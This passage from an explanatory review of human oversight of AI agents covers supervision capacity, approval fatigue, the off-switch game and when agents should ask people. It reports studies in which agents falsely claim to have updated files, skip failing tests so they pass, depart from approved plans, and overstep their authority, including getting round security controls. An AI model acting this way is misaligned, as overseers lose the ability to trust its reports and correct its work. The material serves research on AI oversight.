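- **Control in advance** meant writing standing instructions about the project, listing things the agent must never delete, and deciding how much it could do without asking.
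- **Co-planning** meant going through a draft plan with the agent and dividing the work into small pieces that they could test separately. Some developers also wrote a few central lines of code for the agent to build on.
- **Real-time monitoring** was rare, probably because the pieces were small and quickly finished. When an agent did go wrong, one developer found that redirecting it didn't work and started again with a better prompt.
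- **Review afterwards** was the form they discussed most. It included reading the code, running tests and asking the agent for corrections.

Several developers nevertheless felt they had little control over how the agent worked. One reason was that they relied mainly on the prompt for each task and made little use of standing instructions. Agents also sometimes ignored instructions. One developer used an agent that another team had set up, and didn't know who had chosen the model. Others couldn't tell how the agent reasoned or what happened to the data they gave it.

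Their experience points to a weakness of limits that exist only as text. If the coordinator writes "stay away from the north face" in the instructions, the drones' safety depends on every agent obeying. Control software that blocks any route across the north face keeps the drones away from it even when an agent ignores the instruction.

Developers found it hard to judge how much to explain when planning with an agent. If they gave too little detail, the agent filled the gaps badly, but giving too much could take longer than doing the task by hand. Because they had put so much effort into the plan, some developers later assumed that the result was good if the plan looked good, instead of examining the work.

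### When agents depart from the plan

That assumption is risky because agents don't always follow a plan that a user has approved. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for "delegation failures", in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user didn't expect or want, even if it finishes the task. They found 6,623 reports and sorted them into 23 categories in seven groups, a taxonomy they call MANDATE.

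| Group | Share of reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time and resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress |
| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | The agent departs from a plan the user approved |
| False reports | 17.3% | It reports updating a file that it never changed |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | The user wants only advice, but it rewrites the document |
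| Poor conduct towards the user | 6.8% | It gives wrong answers with great confidence |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | It reveals customers' names and reservations |
| Meeting a target but missing its purpose | 1.9% | Asked to make failing tests pass, it sets them to be skipped |

Reports of agents departing from the expected course, such as an agreed plan, made up 11.5 percent of the total, while complaints about the plan itself, for instance that it was needlessly complicated, made up only 1.8 percent. Reading the plan more carefully wouldn't have helped users whose agent didn't follow it.

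Reddit posts can't show how often each failure happens, because people tend to write about what annoys or surprises them. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered, the answers were almost unrelated to how often each failure appeared on Reddit. Failures to follow instructions or plans may also be becoming less common. Their share of reports fell from 31 to 21 percent over the 18 months, while the share about wasted time and resources grew.

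The 73 users also rated how serious each kind of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They expected more serious failures to be harder to notice. For example, they rated getting around a security control as the most serious failure, and it may leave no trace in the agent's replies. Mittal and colleagues suggest that software should group an agent's actions under the user's goals instead of listing them chronologically. A user could then see where the agent had departed from the plan without reading the whole log, though the researchers haven't tested this.

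## How many agents one person can supervise

Agents don't always follow the plan a person has approved, so someone may need to watch them work. How many agents one person can watch depends on how much attention each one needs. Roboticists had a way to estimate this number long before language-model agents existed.

### The fan-out formula

Suppose an agent works usefully for a time N without attention and then needs a person for a time I before it can continue. It takes up a fraction I/(N + I) of the person's time. Fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep usefully at work, is the inverse of that fraction:

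**fan-out = (N + I)/I = N/I + 1**

Olsen and Goodrich derived this formula for robots in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. If each agent can work alone for 18 minutes (N) and then needs 2 minutes of attention (I), one person can supervise 10 agents (the fan-out). The person spends two minutes on each agent in turn and returns to the first after 20 minutes, just as it needs help again. A thousand such agents would need 100 supervisors.

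Fan-out rises if agents can work alone for longer or need less time from the person, but these two goals can conflict. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes its orders in formal logic. It might run for a long time without help, but writing the orders could take the person more time than the robot saves.

Olsen and Wood tested the formula in *Fan-out* in 2004 with simulated robots that searched a maze for ten targets. Eight people competed for cash prizes in each test. Each person had 18 robots, more than they could use, and the researchers measured the average number moving at once.

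| What the robot does at an obstacle | Robots moving, 35% of maze blocked | Robots moving, 22% of maze blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a way round | 5.1 | 9.1 |

More capable robots and easier mazes both increased fan-out, as the formula predicts. The time per robot calculated from the formula was about the same for all three robot types, which makes sense because they had the same controls. It rose by 25 to 46 percent when people had to scroll on a smaller screen.

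Faster robots reduced fan-out because they reached the next obstacle sooner. When the simplest robots moved three times as fast, the average number in motion fell from 2.5 to 0.9, so people couldn't keep even one moving all the time. But the total distance covered stayed about the same because each robot moved faster. A person with three fast agents may get as much done as a person with ten slow ones.

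Fan-out also depends on how far the person trusts the agents. Olsen and Wood first measured N by timing robots that ran without a person, which gave values that were too high. People often stepped in before a robot got stuck, or gave it only short trips because they didn't trust it with longer ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can work alone from how long the person thinks it can. In that study, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out. If the supervisor in the example trusts the agents for only 8 of their 18 minutes, fan-out drops from 10 to 5.

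With language models, it is often hard to tell when N has run out. A robot that hits a wall stops moving, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may keep writing code for hours and appear to be working normally. The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem worked for 28.7 hours without human steering. If N is 28.7 hours and I is two minutes, the formula implies that one person could supervise more than 860 agents. But a computer checked every step of that proof, so nobody had to watch for mathematical mistakes. Agents that draft contracts might run just as long without asking for anything, but nobody could assume that all of that time was useful.

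### Queues, switching and dependence

The formula assumes that each agent needs help just as the person finishes with the previous one. In practice, several agents will sometimes need help at once. The table shows a standard queueing calculation in which N and I vary randomly, following exponential distributions, but still average 18 and 2 minutes.

| Agents | Working at any moment | Average wait for the supervisor | Supervisor busy |
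|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 | 1 minute | 48% of the time |
| 10 | 7.5 | 4 minutes | 83% |
| 15 | 8.8 | 11 minutes | 98% |

With perfect timing, nine of the ten agents would be working at any moment, instead of 7.5. Five more agents would add little more than one working agent and leave the supervisor almost no time for an emergency. This may partly explain why, at Anthropic, most delays in sessions with Claude come from agents waiting for a person.

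Interaction time (I) also grows with the number of agents. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: looking over all the robots to choose one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out what it should do next, and giving the command. The first two take longer when there are more robots in more varied situations. If this adds half a minute to each visit in the example, fan-out falls from 10 to about 8, and a thousand agents need 122 supervisors instead of 100.

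The formula also treats agents as independent. If three drones can't start until a fourth has reported, one unanswered question from the fourth stops all four. The supervisor should answer that drone first, but that requires knowing which drones depend on it.

A lead agent can reduce the supervisor's work by answering most of the helpers' questions itself. The rescue coordinator then deals with one agent instead of forty. However, she learns only what the lead agent reports, so she may be able to keep forty drones busy but unable to notice that one is searching the wrong stream.

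### When it is better to wait

Some groups do worse when a person attends to them too often. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for this effect. An operator may do better to let a swarm of robots settle before giving the next command.

The same group's *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012) describes an experiment with 40 simulated robots. When the operator gave a direction, each robot misread it by a random angle, often more than 45 degrees. Every two seconds, each robot then averaged its direction with those of its neighbours, so their directions gradually converged. Each new command brought the errors back, so frequent commands could scatter the swarm. A scattered swarm missed targets because a target counted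 as found only when at least six robots detected it together.

Each of 21 participants searched three areas, each with 40 targets, under three conditions. One condition had no delay. In another, commands took ten seconds to reach the robots, and the robots' positions took ten seconds to reach the screen. The third had the same delays but added a display of the robots' predicted positions.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
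|---|---|---|---|
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectedness of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

With a delay, operators waited to see what a command had done before giving another. They gave about a third fewer commands, and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues take this as considerable support for neglect benevolence. But the operators found fewer targets with the delay, and even with the prediction they found no more than they did with no delay. The experiment is good evidence that frequent commands disrupt such a swarm, but it doesn't show that waiting improves the final result. A more direct test would be to have some operators wait when there is no delay.

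In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014), Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues proved that the effect exists in a class of linear systems and gave a method for calculating the best time for a command. For example, suppose a swarm is halfway into one formation when the operator wants another. If the operator gives the command now, the robots need 60 seconds to rearrange themselves. If the operator waits 20 seconds, they need only 30, so they finish ten seconds earlier. People have trouble judging when to give the command, but in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (2015), Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues found that they can learn to come close to the best timing. Displays that show more clearly how far the swarm has settled can help.

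Language-model agents might show a similar effect. If the coordinator reorders the search while the drones are swapping sections, some may follow the old plan and others the new one. But the robots in the experiment settled because they kept averaging their directions. Language-model agents have no such built-in process, and a mistake may spread among them while the supervisor waits. The coordinator might reasonably save small improvements for the next battery change, but she should immediately stop a drone that is heading for the helicopter.

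### Watching language-model agents at work

People who watch agents at work often miss small mistakes that make the result wrong. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues had 12 employees of a large technology company run three tasks at the same time in Magentic-UI. The participants could change the plan, take over the browser and try again. Even so, many of the completed tasks had wrong results:

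- adding a pizza to a shopping cart: 1 of 9 wrong
- listing all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site: 5 of 10 wrong
- working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes: 10 of 12 wrong

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed that, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

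Participants wanted to do other things while the agents worked, mainly because the agents were slow, but found it tedious to catch up afterwards from the long, repetitive log. One person said it was hard to go back after missing the important point. The study had no group with only one task and no runs without a person, so it can't show how many errors came from divided attention or how many the participants prevented. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also tested new displays on finished runs, where the final design made people more confident but not meaningfully more accurate.

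Supervision seems to help more when a web page is designed to manipulate its visitors. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share the user's data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, on the other eight. They watched recordings of Operator rather than live runs, and could let a recording continue, pause it, or skip the rest to show that they disagreed.

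On ten of the designs, people avoided the manipulation more often when they supervised Operator than when they worked alone. They avoided it equally often on four and less often on two. (The paper's text gives 14 improvements, but its table of results shows ten.) Across all the designs, the average avoidance rate was 72 percent for people working alone and 85 percent for people supervising Operator. At most about a dozen people saw each design in each condition, so chance could explain many of the differences on individual designs.

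The comparison shows that Operator helped the people, but not that the people helped Operator. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator had avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. These five were also where supervised runs did worst:

| Manipulative design | Person alone avoided it | Person supervising Operator avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33% | 80% |
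| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Average of the other 11 designs | 90% | 98% |

Operator was thus fairly good at recognising when to hand over to a person, but people often made the wrong decision. Many of them looked only at what the agent was looking at. One participant said the agent had clicked on a product and they hadn't even seen the others. Thirteen people had to guess why Operator had made a choice, and eight kept switching between its written plan and the browser, often missing actions. People reported noticing no manipulation in 66 percent of the tasks they supervised and 59 percent of those they did alone.

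Some of the improvement came from caution. Participants often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and this counted as avoiding the manipulation even if they hadn't noticed it. Stopping is a sensible response to a suspicious website, but the measured benefit would be smaller if the score also counted finished tasks.

How people divide the work with an agent may matter more than how closely they watch it. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of supervising agents that operate a computer, with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan, but those strategies didn't improve people's success in correcting visible problematic actions as much. Whether people stepped in depended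 partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement. Watching more closely wouldn't necessarily help them recognise it, because a wrong click can look much like a right one.

### Approving one action after another

Many products direct a person's attention to risky moments by making the agent ask permission. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels in Operator, which asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a yes or no, or hand control back so the person can change the details.

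According to the same document, approving each action separately is already showing strain. The fan-out formula helps explain why. Suppose each agent asks for permission every three minutes. A supervisor who takes two minutes over each request can handle only two or three agents. If the supervisor takes ten seconds, the formula gives 19. A quick approval counts the same in the formula whether the supervisor understood the request or didn't read it, so a company that tries to maximise fan-out may reward supervisors for approving requests they haven't read.

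Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that how closely they checked an agent depended on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. Several skipped the agent's reasoning or stopped reading it because it was too long. One had become more careful after reading "horror stories" about agents. Varying their checks this way is reasonable if people judge the risk correctly, but interviews can't show how often they do.

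Approval rates don't show how well a supervisor reviews requests. If 5 of every 100 requests are harmful, a supervisor who rejects exactly those five has the same 95 percent approval rate as one who rejects five at random. Similarly, a supervisor who rarely interrupts may have good agents or may have stopped watching them. Usage logs are informative only if someone also works out which requests deserved approval.

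### What supervision does to the supervisor

A supervisor who starts out careful may not stay that way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents gradually weakens the abilities it requires. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can test in advance everything an agent might do, and checking only the final output misses some errors, so people have to oversee agents while they work.
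2. To do that, they need sustained attention, independent judgement and knowledge of the task.
3. People lose some of each when a machine does most of the work and they mainly approve it.
4. The people responsible for stepping in therefore become less able to do so, especially in the rare cases where it matters most.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could reinforce itself. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agents will learn to write confident summaries.

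The evidence is strongest for lapses of vigilance and for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of automation research, which found that people who move from doing a job to monitoring it lose track of the situation and have trouble taking over. People are also more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. Some developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed assumed code was correct if it passed its tests, and felt distant from code they had to review.

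Evidence that supervisors of agents lose their skills is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite a review of students who relied too much on chatbots, and a study that measured weaker brain connectivity in people while they wrote essays with a language model. This doesn't prove that they would later write worse without one. The students also used AI to do their work rather than to supervise agents that did it. Other evidence comes from developers' own accounts, including a blog post and an anonymous post on Reddit. A programmer who only approves code could plausibly get worse at finding faults in it. To find out how quickly this happens, researchers would have to follow supervisors for months and test them regularly without AI.

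Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations help but also take attention, and can make people trust a wrong answer. The third is that well-aligned agents won't need oversight. They consider this an unproven assumption about future systems, and point out that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now.

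The reply about adaptation is only partly convincing. People may learn which requests deserve attention, as experienced developers already try to do, but only if they find out about the errors they missed. They may not, because approving a harmful request often has no immediate visible effect.

### Remedies and their cost

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies. The drawbacks in the table are mostly practical, and an organisation would have to weigh them for itself. Mitchell and colleagues raise the one about surveillance.

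| Group | Example | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The person writes down a decision before seeing the agent's | Each decision takes longer |
| Choosing what needs approval | The agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the changes together | An early mistake may affect the whole unit |
| Monitoring the oversight | Someone plants known errors to see whether the supervisor finds them | It is a form of workplace surveillance |
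| Training | The person regularly does the task without AI | The work takes longer on those days |
| Scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts | More people have to know the job |
| Roles and incentives | The supervisor doesn't benefit when the agent's work gets approved | Independent people with enough expertise may be hard to find |

Mitchell and colleagues took most of these remedies from earlier research on automation and decision-making. A few are new proposals, such as tracking whether supervisors still ask for more information when the stakes rise. They didn't test any of the remedies, and they call for studies of how well such measures work with agents. They also mention early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too heavily on AI, so a remedy that works in an experiment could still fail in an office where people can switch it off.

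Many of the remedies reduce fan-out. Suppose writing down a decision first adds one minute to each two-minute visit, and breaks and rotation leave each supervisor 45 minutes of oversight per hour. The first change lowers fan-out from 10 to 7, and the second requires a third more supervisors. A thousand agents would then need about 190 supervisors instead of 100. The extra staff may be worth paying for where mistakes are dangerous, but an organisation that budgets for 100 supervisors and expects them to remain fully alert is probably underestimating the cost.

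Planted errors are one of the easier remedies to evaluate, because the organisation knows how many there are. It can use them to estimate d, the chance that a reviewer repairs a wrong output, at least for errors like the planted ones. Small samples give only a rough estimate. If a supervisor finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent. Planting errors may also help supervisors stay alert, because the errors they are looking for are no longer so rare. However, the organisation must remove every planted error that the supervisor misses before an agent acts on it.

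## When agents should stop and ask a person

A supervisor who can't watch every agent has to rely on the agents to bring her the decisions that need her. An agent can defer a decision to her or ask her a clarifying question. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) treats clarifying questions separately because the agent learns a missing fact or preference and then decides for itself. Both take up her limited attention, so asking makes sense only when the answer is likely to be worth more than the interruption.

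### What a person's decision is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the simplest version of the choice between acting and asking a person. A robot is considering an action but is unsure of its worth to a person, U. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. The person knows U, and the robot wants whatever is best for the person.

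- Acting is worth **E[U]**, the average of the possible values of U.
- Stopping is worth **0**.
- Letting a fully rational person decide is worth **E[max(U, 0)]**, because she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative.

The third value is never less than either of the others. For example, suppose the rescue coordinator's lead agent plans to send a drone through a narrow gorge. There is a 0.7 chance that this saves time (U = 10) and a 0.3 chance that the wind wrecks the drone (U = −20). The coordinator knows the gorge well enough to tell which will happen.

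- Acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Asking is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

Asking therefore avoids an expected loss of 6 (0.3 × 20), and is worthwhile if the burden of asking is less than that. In general, the benefit of asking is the smaller of the expected gain from good outcomes and the expected loss from bad ones. It is close to zero when the action is almost certainly good or almost certainly bad.

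If the coordinator decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, asking her is worth 7 − 13e. The 13 is the sum of the loss from good actions she would stop (0.7 × 10) and the loss from bad ones she would allow (0.3 × 20).

| Coordinator's error rate (e) | Value of asking | Highest cost at which asking still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.46 | about 1 | about 0 |

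If the person's error rate is above about 0.46, the agent does better to act alone, even if asking takes no time or effort. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child turn it off.

### When the agent or the person is wrong

In this game, the agent has a reason to ask only because it is uncertain. Suppose the lead agent is wrongly certain that the gorge is safe. It values acting at 10 and asking at 10(1 − e), so it won't ask unless it thinks the coordinator never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any agent that is certain of U. Making agents extremely unsure isn't a good remedy, because an under-confident agent accomplishes little.

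The formula 7 − 13e also assumes that the coordinator is equally likely to err on good and harmful actions. In this example, a tired coordinator who approves everything is wrong 30 percent of the time, so the formula gives 3.1 as the value of asking her. The actual value is 1, the same as acting without asking, because all her errors are approvals of harmful actions.

The person may also lack information that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent has obtained code for deleting files. The agent knows which version of the operating system the code was written for, and the person knows which version the computer runs. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

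| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Asking for approval is worth much less if the request leaves out what the person needs to know. If the agent always asks without describing the code, the person does best by approving whenever the computer runs version 2.0, for an average value of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. If the agent could tell the person which code it had, she would approve only the matching pairs, and the average would rise to 2.

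The original game also assigns no penalty for using the person's time. Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the game's main results depend on this assumption, as Garber and colleagues point out.

### Whether models ask at the right moments

When asking a person has a downside, the agent needs a threshold for when to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive one in *Act or Escalate?* for the case where the person's answer is always right. The agent should ask when its chance of being right is below **1 − (loss from asking / loss from a mistake)**. If a mistake is four times as bad as asking, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75 percent.

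Researchers tested eight models on decisions such as predicting whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking. Each model first learned how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases. GPT-5-mini handed over half of its decisions when that accuracy was 53 percent, while GPT-5-nano already did so at 91 percent. A company that replaced one with the other could therefore get far more or far fewer questions without changing its policy. Larger models weren't consistently more or less cautious.

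The next table shows how often two of the models chose correctly between acting and asking when the right threshold was 75 percent.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told what mistakes cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost calculation raised its score to almost 100 percent, even on a kind of decision that wasn't in the training data. But when the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the model made one up and its score fell to about 84 percent. It had learned to use an estimate of its own accuracy but not to make one. Making the estimate is harder, since DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models overestimated their accuracy in 66 percent of the 304 combinations of model and condition they examined.

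An agent may also fail to notice that it lacks information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid, made vague or contradicted three to five necessary facts in each of 300 database and software tasks. One database task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about the actual gaps. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved within three attempts.

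| Model | Database, all facts given | Database, has to ask | Software, all facts given | Software, has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |

On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps and GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14 percent. On the software tasks, no model asked about more than 36 percent. These results exaggerate how often agents fail in ordinary work, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models could almost never solve without asking, and missing a single gap meant failing the task. The models are also several generations old. After training that rewarded relevant questions, a 32-billion-parameter model got better at both asking and solving tasks, so newer models may well do better.

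Opus 4.6 couldn't have asked all its questions at the start of a database task, because most gaps became apparent only once it had looked at the data. It asked about 11 percent of the gaps when it could see only the task description, compared with 61 percent when it could also look at the data. A supervisor who answers questions about the plan should therefore expect more questions during the run.

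*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise a question as ambiguous and still rarely ask what the user meant, though Claude models asked most often. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic study found that on complex tasks Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. That is encouraging, but the number of questions doesn't show whether Claude Code asked the right ones.

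### Working with a person who can help

An agent that can ask a person questions can produce better work but complete fewer tasks. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) compared agents that worked alone with agents that could also message a person and wait for a reply. The agents planned trips, wrote the related-work sections of papers and analysed tables of data.

When a language model played the person, the best design for collaboration scored higher on finished work than agents working alone, but the teams ran out of steps more often. GPT-4o's finished travel plans scored 0.67 with the simulated person and 0.59 alone, but it finished 74 percent of plans with the simulated person and 87 percent alone. If unfinished plans count as zero, GPT-4o did slightly better alone (0.52 against 0.49), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did better with the simulated person (0.64 against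 0.57).

All 150 sessions with 99 real participants produced a result. Participants preferred the result to what the agent produced alone in 86 percent of the travel cases, 74 percent of the data analyses and 66 percent of the related-work sections. This is good evidence that people added something, probably including preferences missing from the original request. But participants were judging work they had helped to make, and Shao and colleagues didn't measure how well people did without the agent.

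They also found communication failures in 65 percent of the real sessions. In one session, an agent kept hitting the same errors in its code but didn't ask for help or use the person's suggestions. The models are from 2024, and current ones probably get stuck less often.

*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested more directly whether models involve a person when it helps. A model and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze. Only one figure could move per turn, and the team won when either reached the exit. The model could move its own figure or give the move to the person, with or without a suggested direction. Four of the paper's authors played the person, across 480 games in total. The table shows how often each model gave the person the first move.

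| Model | Model's figure closer | Equal distance | Person's figure closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three models that could reliably solve the maze alone usually chose the right times to involve the person. Command R, which solved only 22 percent of mazes alone, involved the person often but at the wrong times. How often an agent involves a person is therefore a poor measure of how well it collaborates.

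No model ever gave up the first move without suggesting a direction. That was reasonable here because the model saw the whole maze, while the person saw only the area around their own figure, so it need not indicate a reluctance to defer. The person's advantage was being closer to the exit. The experiment doesn't show whether these models would defer to someone who knew more than they did, as the coordinator does about the gorge. Li and colleagues treat the results as descriptive because the study had four models and four players, and the players knew its purpose.

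### Training a group to call on an expert

*Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes HILA, a system that trains a group of agents to decide when to defer to an expert. Three agents work on the same problem for three rounds. In each round, every agent sees the others' latest answers and chooses whether to endorse one of them, write a new answer, or ask the expert and adopt the expert's answer.

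An agent earns 1 for a correct answer, minus a small charge for writing a new answer and a larger one for asking. Training compares each action's reward with the average of the three and makes the above-average actions more likely. With charges of 0.1 and 0.3, the comparison works like this:

| Situation | Endorse | Write new | Ask | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the expert is right | 0 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
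| All three would be right | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.87 |

The agent learns to ask in the first situation and to endorse in the second. Separately, HILA trains the underlying model on the expert's worked answers, so it needs less help later.

In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini acted as the expert for agents based on Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model. On all five benchmarks, HILA beat the best group without an expert, for example by 89.9 to 84.9 percent on school mathematics (GSM8K) and by 35.8 to 20.5 percent on competition mathematics (AMC). Much of that lead came from having a stronger model to ask, since HILA already scored 33.3 percent on AMC before any training. Learning when to ask changed accuracy little but reduced the share of actions that called on the expert. After the full training, which included the expert's answers, accuracy was higher and that share had fallen from 29 to 17 percent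 on GSM8K and from 19 to 5 percent on general-knowledge questions (MMLU).

The expert's ability mattered a great deal, as the off-switch example suggests. Before training, HILA scored 36.7 percent on AMC with GPT-4o as the expert but 17.5 percent with GPT-3.5 Turbo, less than the best group scored without an expert.

Yang and colleagues also collected answers from 20 PhD students. For each problem, the students wrote a short idea for solving it and a full line of reasoning that included the final answer. The researchers gave the agents one or the other at the start, or gave them a student's answer only when they asked. These are the percentages of correct answers on a separate set of problems:

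| What people contributed | GSM8K | AMC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (GPT-4o answers when agents ask) | 77.3 | 33.3 | 67.3 |
| Answers when agents ask | 78.7 | 61.7 | 75.3 |
| A short idea at the start, then GPT-4o on request | 78.3 | 34.2 | 79.3 |
| Full reasoning at the start, then GPT-4o on request | 90.7 | 65.8 | 86.7 |
| The students' own answers, without agents | 95.0 | 97.5 | 88.0 |

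The short idea is the closest thing here to strategic input. It raised the MMLU score by 12 points but the two mathematics scores by only about one point each. Full reasoning helped much more, which is unsurprising when it contains the answer. The students' AMC solutions were right 97.5 percent of the time (last row), but agents that read them answered only 65.8 percent of the problems correctly, so they must often have abandoned a correct answer. The experiment shows people augmenting the agents, but the students would have done better working alone. Stronger agents might make better use of the same advice.

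### Several agents with one person to ask

HILA's agents decide separately whether to ask, so two or three of them can ask the expert about the same problem. At a 17 percent rate of asking, at least one of the three would ask in 43 percent of rounds if their choices were independent. The repeated questions mattered little in this experiment because the expert was a model or a set of stored answers, but they would add to a busy coordinator's work.

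When agents decide separately whether to ask a person, they can ask too many questions or too few. Suppose forty drones face the gorge with the same odds as before, and one answer would settle the matter for all of them. Each drone would gain 6 from the answer.

- If a question costs 5, all forty agents ask, at a total cost of 200, although one question would have been enough.
- If a question costs 10, none of them asks, although the group would have gained 240.

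A shared list of open questions would help with both problems if agents could add to a question another agent had already raised, noting how the answer would affect them. The coordinator would then see when one answer affects forty drones. She should take more care over that answer, because a mistake would wreck all forty.

Agents with unrelated questions still compete for the same person's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that each lack one fact. An agent can search for the fact, work on other parts of its task, or put a question in the person's queue and withdraw it if a search succeeds first. If there is a 60 percent chance that the fact is in the records, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 30 percent chance of success. After one, two and three failures, the next search's chance of success falls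 to about 21, 14 and 8 percent, and at some point asking becomes the better choice.

An agent with other work to do may be right to ask earlier, because it can keep working while it waits. Wang and colleagues also prove that no ranking based on each agent's situation alone always gives the best order for answering questions. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other if they shared the same person. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it cut average costs by 18 to 31 percent compared with three standard rules for when to ask. They assume that the person's answers are always right and that no two agents need the same fact, so their model doesn't cover the forty drones.

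A lead agent can also answer on the person's behalf. Suppose the lead agent wrongly judges 20 percent of proposals like the gorge flight and the coordinator wrongly judges 5 percent. By the formula above, the lead agent's decision is worth 4.4 and the coordinator's 6.35, so passing the question on is worthwhile only if the added burden is less than about 2. For routine questions, the lead agent should probably answer. But if it is a copy of the same model as the helper, it probably shares the helper's errors, and its approval could be worth no more than letting the helper act.

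The lead agent also has to recognise which questions need the person, often with little information. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), the lead agent receives only a helper's report and can't see its work in progress. In *Hermes* (2026), the helpers see only the task that the lead agent gives them, never the original problem. A drone's agent that hasn't been told about the hiker's bad knee can't ask whether it changes the route, and the lead agent may not realise that the question has come up.

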